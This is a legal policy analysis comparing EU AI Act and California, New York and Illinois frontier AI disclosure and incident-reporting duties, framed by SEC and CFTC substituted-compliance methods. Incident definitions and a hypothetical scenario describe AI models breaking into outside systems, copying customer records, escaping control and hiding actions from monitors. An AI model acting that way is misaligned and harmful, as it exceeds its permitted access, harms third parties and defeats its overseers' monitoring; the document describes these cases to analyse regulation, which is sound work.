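The SEC lets dealers use different accounting rules, so two dealers with identical businesses can report different figures on the same lines. Suppose two such dealers, A and B, each have $200 million in cash and $200 million in bank loans. Clients owe each dealer $500 million on some swaps, and each dealer owes the same clients $400 million on others. Every client owes its dealer more than the dealer owes the client.

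Dealer A's accounting rules let it offset the two amounts for each client and report only the difference, while Dealer B's rules require it to report both in full. The example is realistic, because American rules allow such offsetting more readily than the international standards common in Europe.

| Line on the form ($ million) | Dealer A | Dealer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 200 | 200 |
| Owed by clients on swaps | 100 | 500 |
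| **Total assets** | **300** | **700** |
| Owed to clients on swaps | 0 | 400 |
| Bank loans | 200 | 200 |
| **Equity (assets minus liabilities)** | **100** | **100** |

An analyst who measures safety by dividing equity by total assets gets 33% for dealer A and 14% for dealer B. Dealer A looks more than twice as safe, although the two are equally safe. If the analyst only wants to know how much equity each dealer has, the reports are equally good. Whether two reports are equivalent therefore depends on what the reader needs to know.

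Under a rule-by-rule test, the headings would match perfectly. The analyst can tell from the note naming each dealer's accounting rules that the figures may not be comparable, but the note does not give the missing $400 million. If dealer A added one line stating the amount it had offset, the analyst could add it back and get $700 million for both dealers. A foreign form that included that figure could therefore be more informative than an exact copy of the domestic form, even if its headings were quite different.

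Firms can also exploit this freedom. Fung and colleagues note that American manufacturers cut their overall releases of harmful chemicals after they had to publish the amounts, but that some made only "paper" changes in how they estimated or defined the releases.

### When authorities need matching items

The CFTC and the SEC both described their methods as outcomes-based, but both wanted matching data when their own staff had to use it. This does not show that disclosure duties always need a rule-by-rule test.

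The SEC accepted French reporting rules even though they lacked the lines on the American form, on the condition that dealers supply those lines. An authority can therefore judge a foreign law by its outcomes and still prescribe a format for the information it needs.

Direct use also does not always require a common format. Investors use prospectuses directly, yet Australia and New Zealand accept documents that issuers prepare under each other's rules. An investor can read one prospectus at a time and ask an adviser about anything unfamiliar. The American agencies wanted to combine figures from many firms by computer, which is hard when items are missing or unfamiliar. The case for matching items is strongest when readers must add up or rank data from many firms, and much weaker when a few experts read each report in full.

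Agencies may also prefer their own forms out of habit or because they want control. The SEC's concessions on accounting and deadlines suggest that it was not simply insisting on American paperwork, but the evidence comes from only two agencies in one country and one industry.

Disclosing matching items is useful only if people agree on how to measure them. Accountants have detailed rules for measuring a line such as "total assets", but even under those rules the figure for the same business can be $300 million or $700 million. Weil and colleagues argue that where no agreed measures exist, governments may have to consider tools other than disclosure, such as safety standards. If an authority prescribes common headings anyway, readers may compare figures that measure different things.

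## EU and US frontier AI disclosure duties compared by both methods

There are few agreed measures of how dangerous an AI model is. California, New York and Illinois let each company set its own danger thresholds and choose its own tests, and the EU also leaves companies a good deal of choice. Yet all four have laws that require the largest developers to explain how they manage severe risks, report on each new model and tell an authority about serious incidents. Many of these companies fall under all four laws, so a report written for one government could in principle serve another.

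### The four laws in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has two layers of duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53 requires nearly all of these companies to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers the first two of these duties.

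Article 55 adds four duties for models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable ones. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

Article 55 is brief, and most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that does not sign must still obey Article 55, but it can show compliance in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to delay rules on high-risk AI systems, but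 kept the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

In the United States, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that the governor signed in March 2026 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect the same day, but its duties on safety frameworks and outside audits start in 2028.

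The three states use almost the same definitions. A frontier model is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model's contribution must be giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

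Congress has not passed a frontier AI disclosure law. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers events up to June 2026. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress adopt a light federal law and override state AI laws. An executive order in June invited companies to give the government access to their models before release, but they do not have to take part.

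| | EU (with the Code) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Full text to the EU's AI Office, public summary if needed | Published, with redactions | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| Model report | Full text to the AI Office, public summary if needed | Published by the day of release | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
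| Risks from internal use | No separate regular report | Confidential summary every three months | Same | Same |
| Reportable incidents | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breach, violation of fundamental rights | Theft of or tampering with the model, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Same | Same |
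| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, by type | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If lives are in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Outside check | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Company discloses how far it used any | Same | Same, plus a yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
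| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York |

The EU's lower threshold covers many more models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10²⁶ operations and about 15 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Companies seldom publish these figures, so the true numbers are probably higher. Recognition would not help a company with a model in the lower band, because no American state requires a report that could replace the European one.

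### Safety frameworks

California and the EU are the best pair to test because their laws already apply. In this hypothetical test, each must decide whether the other's rules could stand in for its own, leaving aside whether it has the legal power to accept them.

California's framework must cover ten topics, including the company's danger thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. Most of these topics have a counterpart in the Code. An exception is the description of how the company incorporates national and international standards. The Code also calls for companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and California's list has nothing similar.

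Both regimes therefore fail a strict rule-by-rule test, but the missing forecast matters much more than the missing paragraph on standards. A regulator can use a forecast to estimate how long it has to prepare for a more dangerous model.

For the outcome test, the most important difference is who can read the framework. The California Legislature wrote that its law should give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. Companies must publish the whole framework, except for redactions to protect interests such as trade secrets and security, and must explain what kind of material they removed and why. Under the Code, a company gives the AI Office an unredacted framework but has to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. If companies could follow the Code instead of California's law, Californians could have less information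 than they do now, even though the European document contains more.

California could fix this with one condition, that the company publish the framework it has already written for the EU. The reverse case is harder because, although the AI Office could ask for an unredacted copy of a Californian framework, that framework might not discuss all the risks EU rules cover. As CSIS points out, the EU also covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, which none of the American laws mention. The company would have to address those missing risks in a second document.

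Companies may disclose more in practice than the law guarantees. California and New York both note in their laws that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. An authority that looked only at current behaviour might accept the Code without conditions, but a company could later stop publishing and still comply with the Code. The SEC faced the same choice over European dealers' liquid assets and insisted on a guarantee.

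The California and New York texts differ slightly, but the same document may satisfy both. California requires a framework that "describes how" a company "approaches" each topic, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the company "handles" it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* calls the two frameworks identical, but under a strict text comparison they would not be. Under an outcome test, New York would look at the published document and accept it if it were detailed enough. New Yorkers can read it on the same website as Californians, so the state does not need anyone to forward it.

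### Model reports

When a company releases a new frontier model, California requires it to publish a report with seven basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The EU's counterpart is the Safety and Security Model Report. Companies that sign the Code must submit it to the AI Office before they put the model on the market, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI.

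A comparison of contents is most likely to mislead here. The European report covers all four of California's risk topics, usually in more depth, so an official who checked only those topics would approve it. But the AI Office receives the report in confidence, and the public gets a summary only under the same limited duty that applies to frameworks, so a researcher in California who wanted to check the company's claims might have nothing to read.

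If an official added publication to the list of required matches, the European rules would fail. They would also fail for lacking smaller items on California's list, such as a way for the public to contact the developer. A rule-by-rule test gives both gaps the same weight unless someone first decides which gaps matter, and that decision depends on what the report is for.

The AI Office would have a different complaint, that Californian reports can give too little detail. Suppose a company treats a model as a biological danger if it scores 60 or more out of 100 on a test of laboratory knowledge, and its new model scores 55. In California the company might summarise this as "below our threshold", which would not show readers whether the model scored 55 or 5. The Code calls for more, including the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office could then see how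 close the model came and ask whether 60 was a sensible limit.

Results from different companies are hard to compare in every jurisdiction. A model that scores 30 on one company's test might score higher on another company's easier test. Illinois requires machine-readable risk summaries, which are easier to collect by computer, but it does not prescribe a common test. A table of results from different companies could therefore be as misleading as the two dealers' balance sheets were when the dealers followed different accounting rules.

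California and the EU have good reasons for requiring reports for different readers. California's report is public, so outside experts can challenge it and customers can act on it. The EU's report goes confidentially to regulators, so it can contain details that would help someone build a weapon or steal the model. If either jurisdiction accepted the other's report as a full substitute, the readers its own report serves would be worse off.

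### Incident reports

The states have copied California's four types of "critical safety incident" almost word for word. Matched against the Code, they look like this:

| Incident in California | Closest European category | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury | Serious cybersecurity breach (5 days) | Yes, and the EU does not require an injury |
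| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Death (10 days), serious harm to health or property (15 days) | Yes |
| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | Death (10 days), serious harm to health (15 days) | Mostly, though minor injuries may not count |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | None, unless it leads to one of the listed harms | No |

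A Californian official using the CFTC's 2013 method would probably accept the European rules for the first three types and make an exception for the fourth. All the European deadlines are within California's 15 days. But companies send these reports to the AI Office, so California's Office of Emergency Services would learn nothing from them. Under an outcome test, the official would reject the European rules for all four types unless companies also sent copies to California.

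Even with copies, California would miss the fourth type, which may be the most valuable. It is the only type that does not require injury or damage, so it can give warning before a disaster.

Copies of Californian reports would not help the AI Office much, because many incidents would not have to be reported in California. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that amendments to SB 53 had narrowed some types of incident to those that actually cause harm. If a model shut down part of a power grid for an hour and nobody was hurt, a company might have to report it to the AI Office within two days but not to Californian authorities at all.

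The Code also calls for more detailed incident reports than the states do. The states ask for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Under the Code, companies describe the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective action and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). They must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem, then a final report within 60 days. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

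An assessing authority should also check whether the foreign authority is allowed to pass reports on. California's law allows reports to be sent to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York lets its office share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include the EU's AI Office. If it does, New York could agree to share reports with the AI Office, which California may be unable to do.

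### A break-in during a test

*Trust but Verify*, Carnegie's report on SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), notes that AI models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. The four laws treat such an event very differently.

Suppose a San Francisco company has signed the EU Code and plans to release a new frontier model in Europe and the United States. Staff in New York and Chicago helped to develop it. The New York work matters because that state's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The company tells the model to attack a simulated network, but an engineer has accidentally left the model connected to the internet. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, the company discovers that the model broke into a real logistics firm and copied its customer records. Nobody was hurt, and repairs will cost $2 million.

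All three American laws are then in force, and each has the same four questions:

1. **Did someone gain unauthorised access to the model's weights and cause death or injury?** No, the model broke into another firm's server.
2. **Did a catastrophic risk materialise and cause harm?** Probably not. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed dangers, but $2 million is far below $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that any harm counts once such a risk begins to materialise, but this is a strained reading.
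3. **Did a loss of control cause death or bodily injury?** No.
4. **Did the model deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring?** Not on these facts, since its target was an outside firm.

The company therefore does not have to report the break-in to any of the three states. It must regularly send each of them a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which might mention the incident if the company counts testing as internal use and reassesses the risk. It also must not make misleading public statements about catastrophic risk, but neither duty guarantees that the states will hear about the incident.

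In the EU, the company should report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. The company has to judge for itself whether the breach was serious. The model was not yet on the market, but the Code's incident duties apply throughout a model's life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

A company that had not signed the Code would have two arguments for staying silent. First, the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the parties could dispute whether an accidental connection to the internet counts as such testing. Second, the Act's own definition of a serious incident does not list cybersecurity breaches separately. The AI Office could reply that the theft of customer records seriously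 harmed property or violated data protection rights.

Small changes to the facts produce different answers:

| What happened | EU (Code signatory) | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in, nobody hurt | 6 February | No report | No report |
| The model also hid its actions from the company's monitors, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk | 6 February | 16 February | 4 February |
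| The model got out of control and broke into a hospital instead, and a patient died | 3 February if it caused serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, otherwise 6 February | 16 February | 4 February |

In the second case, the state laws exclude deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The company designed this test to elicit hacking, so the exclusion would probably not apply. In the third, if other patients were still in imminent danger, the state laws would also require the company to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

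Nobody has to publish the report in any of these cases, so the logistics firm's customers would have to learn of the break-in some other way. The states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymous, combined information, starting with California's first annual report on 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

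Under a rule-by-rule test, the European rules nearly match California's list of incidents, and the company would still owe California no report on the original break-in under either set of rules. An outcome test would start with what California wants incident reports to achieve. If the aim is to warn the state that models can do serious harm, California's own law misses an obvious warning, and R(D) is low. The European rules would then do better on this incident, provided the company sent California a copy of its European report. This example supports Singer and colleagues' recommendation that California ensure the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents.

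### Voluntary commitments and enforcement

An assessing authority must also check which European rules bind the company. Meta, for example, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. A non-signatory has to report serious incidents "without undue delay" under Article 55, but it has not promised to do so within two, five, ten or 15 days, or to write a Model Report in the form the Code describes. California could therefore limit recognition to signatories, much as the SEC required German dealers to be subject to the listed EU rules and to obey them.

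CSET writes that European regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the Act, but the Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Even if a company has signed the Code, a Californian official would want to know whether it keeps its commitments and whether the AI Office checks.

On paper the AI Office is the strongest of the four supervisors. It can demand information, get access to models and, if necessary, have them recalled. The EU's maximum fine is also the largest, at €600 million for a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the states. The states' main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face those fines.

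California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no general power to specify what companies must put in their frameworks. Only the Attorney General can sue. New York's office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of supervision, which should make it easier to hire qualified staff.

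These powers and budgets show what the supervisors could do, but there is little evidence yet of what any of them has done. The EU has had its enforcement powers for four months, California's law is less than a year old, and the Illinois and New York laws have not taken effect. An authority that ran an outcome test today would have to judge those two states almost entirely on the texts of their laws.

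Illinois may eventually produce the best evidence on reliability. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Under the statute, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its framework and disclosure duties, although *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from Morrison Foerster, describes these as safety audits of frontier models. Under the Code, outside evaluators test the model itself, unless it is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find suitable experts. An Illinois auditor might therefore confirm that a developer followed its procedures without finding out whether they work. European evaluators might find a dangerous capability but not notice that the developer had ignored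 its framework.

### How far the published comparisons agree

CSIS sees an emerging consensus on how to govern frontier models. It compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It attributes the similarity partly to overlap among the experts and companies involved. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported an earlier Californian bill and then chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU Code. CSIS finds much less agreement on which models, risks and incidents to cover.

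The CSIS comparison is right at the level of headings, but it understates how much the laws differ for anyone who has to rely on the reports. CSIS counts publication of the framework as a similarity, although it acknowledges that companies may redact or summarise. For a Californian reader, a full framework is very different from a summary that the company may not have to publish.

CSIS also concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and harms than any state. That is true overall, with two exceptions. California and the other states cover deception of the developer even when nobody is harmed, and they require regular summaries of risks from models that a company uses internally. These summaries may matter more if companies keep their strongest models in-house, because the AI Act applies mainly to models on the European market.

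Deadlines are easy to get wrong in such comparisons. CSIS gives Illinois's usual deadline as 15 days, but the enrolled text requires companies to report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. CSIS also says that companies have longer to report in the EU than under most American bills. This is true of New York and Illinois for most incidents, but California's deadline is shorter than the EU's only in an emergency.

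The law firms disagree in a similar way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states use the same core template, with additions in Illinois such as the audit. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's 72-hour deadline a "marked departure" from California. A company can reasonably treat the states as alike when writing its framework, but not when handling incidents, because its staff might have 12 fewer days to report one in New York.

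Singer and colleagues put more weight on decisions that California has yet to make in implementing its law, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Their "trust but verify" approach relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and on government to check it. If those decisions matter as much as they think, two states with identical statutes could still get reports of very different quality. One of the writers has since joined the AI developer Anthropic, and another now works for the Californian office that receives the reports, so they know the subject well, but some of them have a stake in it.

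Companies may settle part of the matter themselves by following the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts many developers will. A company can write one public framework that covers the topics every government requires, but after an incident it would still have to send reports to authorities in Brussels, Sacramento, New York and Illinois, each with its own form and deadline.

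## "Substantially equivalent" clauses in US state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois each have a way to reduce duplicate reporting, but only between the state and the federal government. If a state agency finds a federal standard good enough, a developer can follow it instead of certain state rules. This is substituted compliance within one country. The three legislatures were planning for federal rules that did not yet exist.

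### From designation to breach

California's clause, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, concerns incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's own and it is "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act, uses almost the same wording. The Illinois General Assembly kept the phrase "substantially equivalent" but added more conditions.

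Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) finds the same basic procedure in all three laws:

1. The state agency designates a federal standard.
2. A developer that wants to use the standard files a declaration with the agency.
3. The developer then complies with the state rule to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If it fails to meet the federal standard, it violates state law.

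The fourth step exposes developers to the same risk that dealers face under the SEC's orders. If New York designates a federal rule with a 24-hour deadline, a developer that has filed a declaration violates New York law by reporting an incident after 48 hours, even though New York's own deadline is 72 hours. The developer can withdraw its declaration and return to the state rule, but the statutes do not provide that withdrawal cures an earlier breach.

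This step also matters because the agencies can designate federal guidance, which is usually not binding. But once a developer has declared that it will follow designated guidance, failing to do so violates state law, so a state could enforce a standard that the federal government had made voluntary. A fine is less certain. New York's penalty clause covers failures to report an incident "as required by" its reporting section, and a court might have to decide whether that includes a requirement found only in federal guidance.

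### What each clause covers

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's power | May designate, by regulation | May designate, by regulation | Must designate, on its website |
| What the federal standard must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, treatment of catastrophic risk, independent audits |
| What the developer can satisfy through it | The incident-reporting section | The duty to report incidents | The whole act |
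| Copies of federal incident reports for the state | Not required | Required, at the same time | Not required |
| If the standard stops qualifying | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must update its guidance |

In California and New York, state law would still require a developer that used the clause to publish its safety framework and model reports, and to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use.

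Illinois offers more relief but makes it harder to obtain. A federal standard must meet all of the Illinois conditions, so a federal law covering only incident reports could qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois. An earlier Morrison Foerster alert noted that the Illinois agency "must" designate qualifying standards. That duty has no deadline, and it has no practical effect until a qualifying standard exists.

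The Illinois conditions also poorly match the state duties that a federal standard would replace. The federal standard must require audits of risk assessment and incident reporting that are equivalent to the state's, or stricter. But the state's audit covers compliance with the act's section on frameworks and model reports, which does not contain the duty to report incidents. The agency would have to compare a federal audit of incident reporting with a state audit that does not directly cover it.

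A more serious gap is that the federal standard must address catastrophic risk in ways "substantially equivalent" to the Illinois act, but no condition expressly requires it to make developers publish anything. Suppose a federal law required detailed frameworks and audits but kept them confidential. The agency could find that this law addressed catastrophic risk as well as the Illinois act does. The text leaves room for developers to argue that they would then no longer have to publish a framework in Illinois. It also leaves room for the state to answer that a developer complies with the act only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard, and that a confidential document does not satisfy a duty to publish.

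### Whether the state still receives the reports

All three statutes provide that a federal standard can qualify even if it does not require developers to report to the state. New York compensates by requiring any developer that uses the clause to send the state office copies of its federal incident reports when it files them. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's mechanism, including the copies, and says it mirrors California's approach. California's approach is similar in most respects, but it does not require developers to send copies.

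In California and Illinois, the state would therefore depend on a federal agency to pass on reports. In 2013, by contrast, the CFTC refused to treat reports to a foreign regulator as a substitute for its own access. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. A legislature might reasonably prefer that one well-equipped federal office receive every report, but the state would then need an agreement with that office, and neither statute requires such an agreement.

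California's annual report covers incidents that the state office has reviewed, so without copies it could leave out those that developers reported only to the federal government. The Attorney General would also find it hard to notice a breach of the federal standard, which weakens the fourth step of the procedure. The statute says only that the California office "may" designate a standard, so the office could avoid these problems by declining to do so until it had access to the reports, though the Illinois agency has less freedom to refuse.

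### When neither rule is stricter

It is easy to tell which of two rules is stricter when they differ in only one respect. For example, New York and California define a critical safety incident in the same way, so New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is clearly stricter than California's 15-day deadline.

Comparison becomes harder when the rules also differ in scope. Let S(D) be the set of incidents that the state rule covers and T(D) its deadline, with S(F) and T(F) the same for the federal rule. The federal rule is at least as strict on both counts only if:

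S(F) includes every incident in S(D), and T(F) ≤ T(D)

If a rule has a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident, neither rule is stricter overall. Suppose that in one year there are ten incidents in which a model escapes control and injures someone, and five in which a model deceives its developer in a way that California would want reported. There are also 20 break-ins that injure nobody, which California's rule does not cover. Three possible federal rules would produce these reports:

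| Rule | Deadline | Injuries | Deception | Break-ins without injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Federal rule A | 3 days | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Federal rule B | 24 hours | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Federal rule C | 30 days | 10 | 5 | 20 | 35 |

Rule A is stricter than California's. Rule B requires faster reporting but covers no cases of deception, while rule C more than doubles the number of reports but allows twice as long to file them. An emergency service would probably prefer B, and an office that studies how models fail would prefer C.

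The agency could still accept B or C as "substantially equivalent", but the statutes do not define that phrase or specify how to weigh speed against scope. The legislative findings give some help. New York's mention two purposes, promptly informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks" and monitoring in case dangerous capabilities emerge. Rule B serves the first purpose for injuries but does little for the second, because it does not cover deception, which can give early warning.

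Even deadlines can be hard to rank, because they may run from different moments. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from no later than when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Suppose a company reaches that point on 1 March and confirms the incident on 11 March. Both states would require a report by 4 March. A federal rule that allowed only 24 hours from confirmation would not require one until 12 March.

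A federal rule could also qualify in some states but not others. A seven-day federal deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days but give developers more than twice as long as New York and Illinois allow. Developers would then have to file a federal report and also meet those two states' deadlines.

Definitions may cause the longest delays, because a state agency cannot compare S(F) with S(D) until it knows what S(F) contains. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

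In California and New York, the clause is closest to a rule-by-rule test applied to one category of rules, with some tolerance for differences. The agency compares reporting requirements and then looks at what the federal standard is intended to do. It does not have to consider how many incidents developers report or whether a federal agency checks compliance. The CFTC and SEC listed foreign supervision among their factors. The states have less need to consider supervision because they can treat a breach of the federal standard as a breach of their own law, but this helps only if they find out about the breach.

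### Designations by December 2026

No state appears to have designated a federal standard by early December 2026. In May, the web page where California's emergency office takes developers' reports, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, offered no federal alternative. In September, Morrison Foerster still described designations as a possibility. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and the Illinois governor had signed his state's law only on 6 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

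The main reason is that there was nothing suitable to designate. The president's June executive order only set up voluntary reviews of new models. In a press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), California Governor Gavin Newsom accused the federal government of failing to create any meaningful AI oversight.

His administration's proposals could also make designation harder. They include wider incident reporting, independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. If the legislature added break-ins without injury to the list of incidents, a federal rule copied from California's current law might no longer be equivalent, in which case the office would have to revoke any designation it had already given that rule. No clause requires anyone to conduct regular reviews or report changes in federal law,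 so an agency could easily miss that the state and federal rules had diverged.

Congress might also make the clauses irrelevant. In June a bipartisan group of House members released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override state laws on AI model development for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one sponsor's office wrote that the frontier laws of all three states would be "federalized", though state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. The draft copies the states' threshold for catastrophic risk, so it would easily pass an equivalence test on that point, but the states would no longer apply the test. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for AI safety rules, objected that the bill would turn a floor for state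 legislation into a federal ceiling.

Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses could help state laws survive a federal law that does not expressly override them. Courts sometimes find that a federal law displaces state law by implication, for example because the two conflict. A state that lets developers comply with its law by following the federal rule can argue that the two do not conflict. The argument is reasonable, but it will be much stronger for a state that has designated the federal rule than for one that has only kept the power to do so.

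### What a clause for EU law would need

None of the three clauses can cover the EU's AI Act or its Code of Practice, because all three apply only to federal standards. An unsuccessful Illinois bill, separate from the one the state enacted, would have recognized EU requirements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would have protected developers from liability for catastrophic harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a report on each model. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could instead have agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, the article on codes of practice.

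That option was simple but loose. The full text of the Illinois bill required the developer only to "produce" a protocol and agree to the European requirements. It did not expressly require the developer to publish the protocol or show that it kept the agreement. The legislature would have decided in advance that the European requirements were good enough, and no agency could have withdrawn that finding if the EU weakened them.

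Adding the words "or foreign" to the enacted clauses would not be enough either. Because the Code covers more incidents than California's law but omits harmless deception of the developer, it is neither stricter than that law nor clearly equivalent to it. A workable clause would need several further changes:

- **The European text.** The clause should specify whether a developer must follow Article 55 or the Code and, if it accepts the Code, should apply only to signatories.
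- **Copies.** Developers should send the state their European incident reports when they send them to the AI Office, as New York already requires for federal reports.
- **Partial designation.** The agency should be able to accept European rules for some incidents and keep its own for the rest, including deception and the 24-hour alert when lives are in imminent danger.
- **A test for each incident.** In place of "stricter", the clause could ask whether the state would receive the same basic facts, by its own deadline, about every incident its law covers.
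- **Changes in EU law.** Developers should have to tell the agency when the European rules change, and the agency should review its designation on a fixed schedule.

With these changes, California could accept European reports of most injuries and catastrophic harm, since the Code's deadlines fit within California's. New York and Illinois could accept far fewer, because most of the Code's deadlines are longer than their 72-hour limit.

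Recognition would save developers little work even in California, because state incident reports are short and a company with a finished European report can copy most of the contents from it in minutes. Safety frameworks take far more work to write, so recognition could save more for those, but only the Illinois clause, of the three, covers them. If Illinois opened that clause to EU law, it would have to add a duty to publish the full framework, because the Code does not require publication in full.
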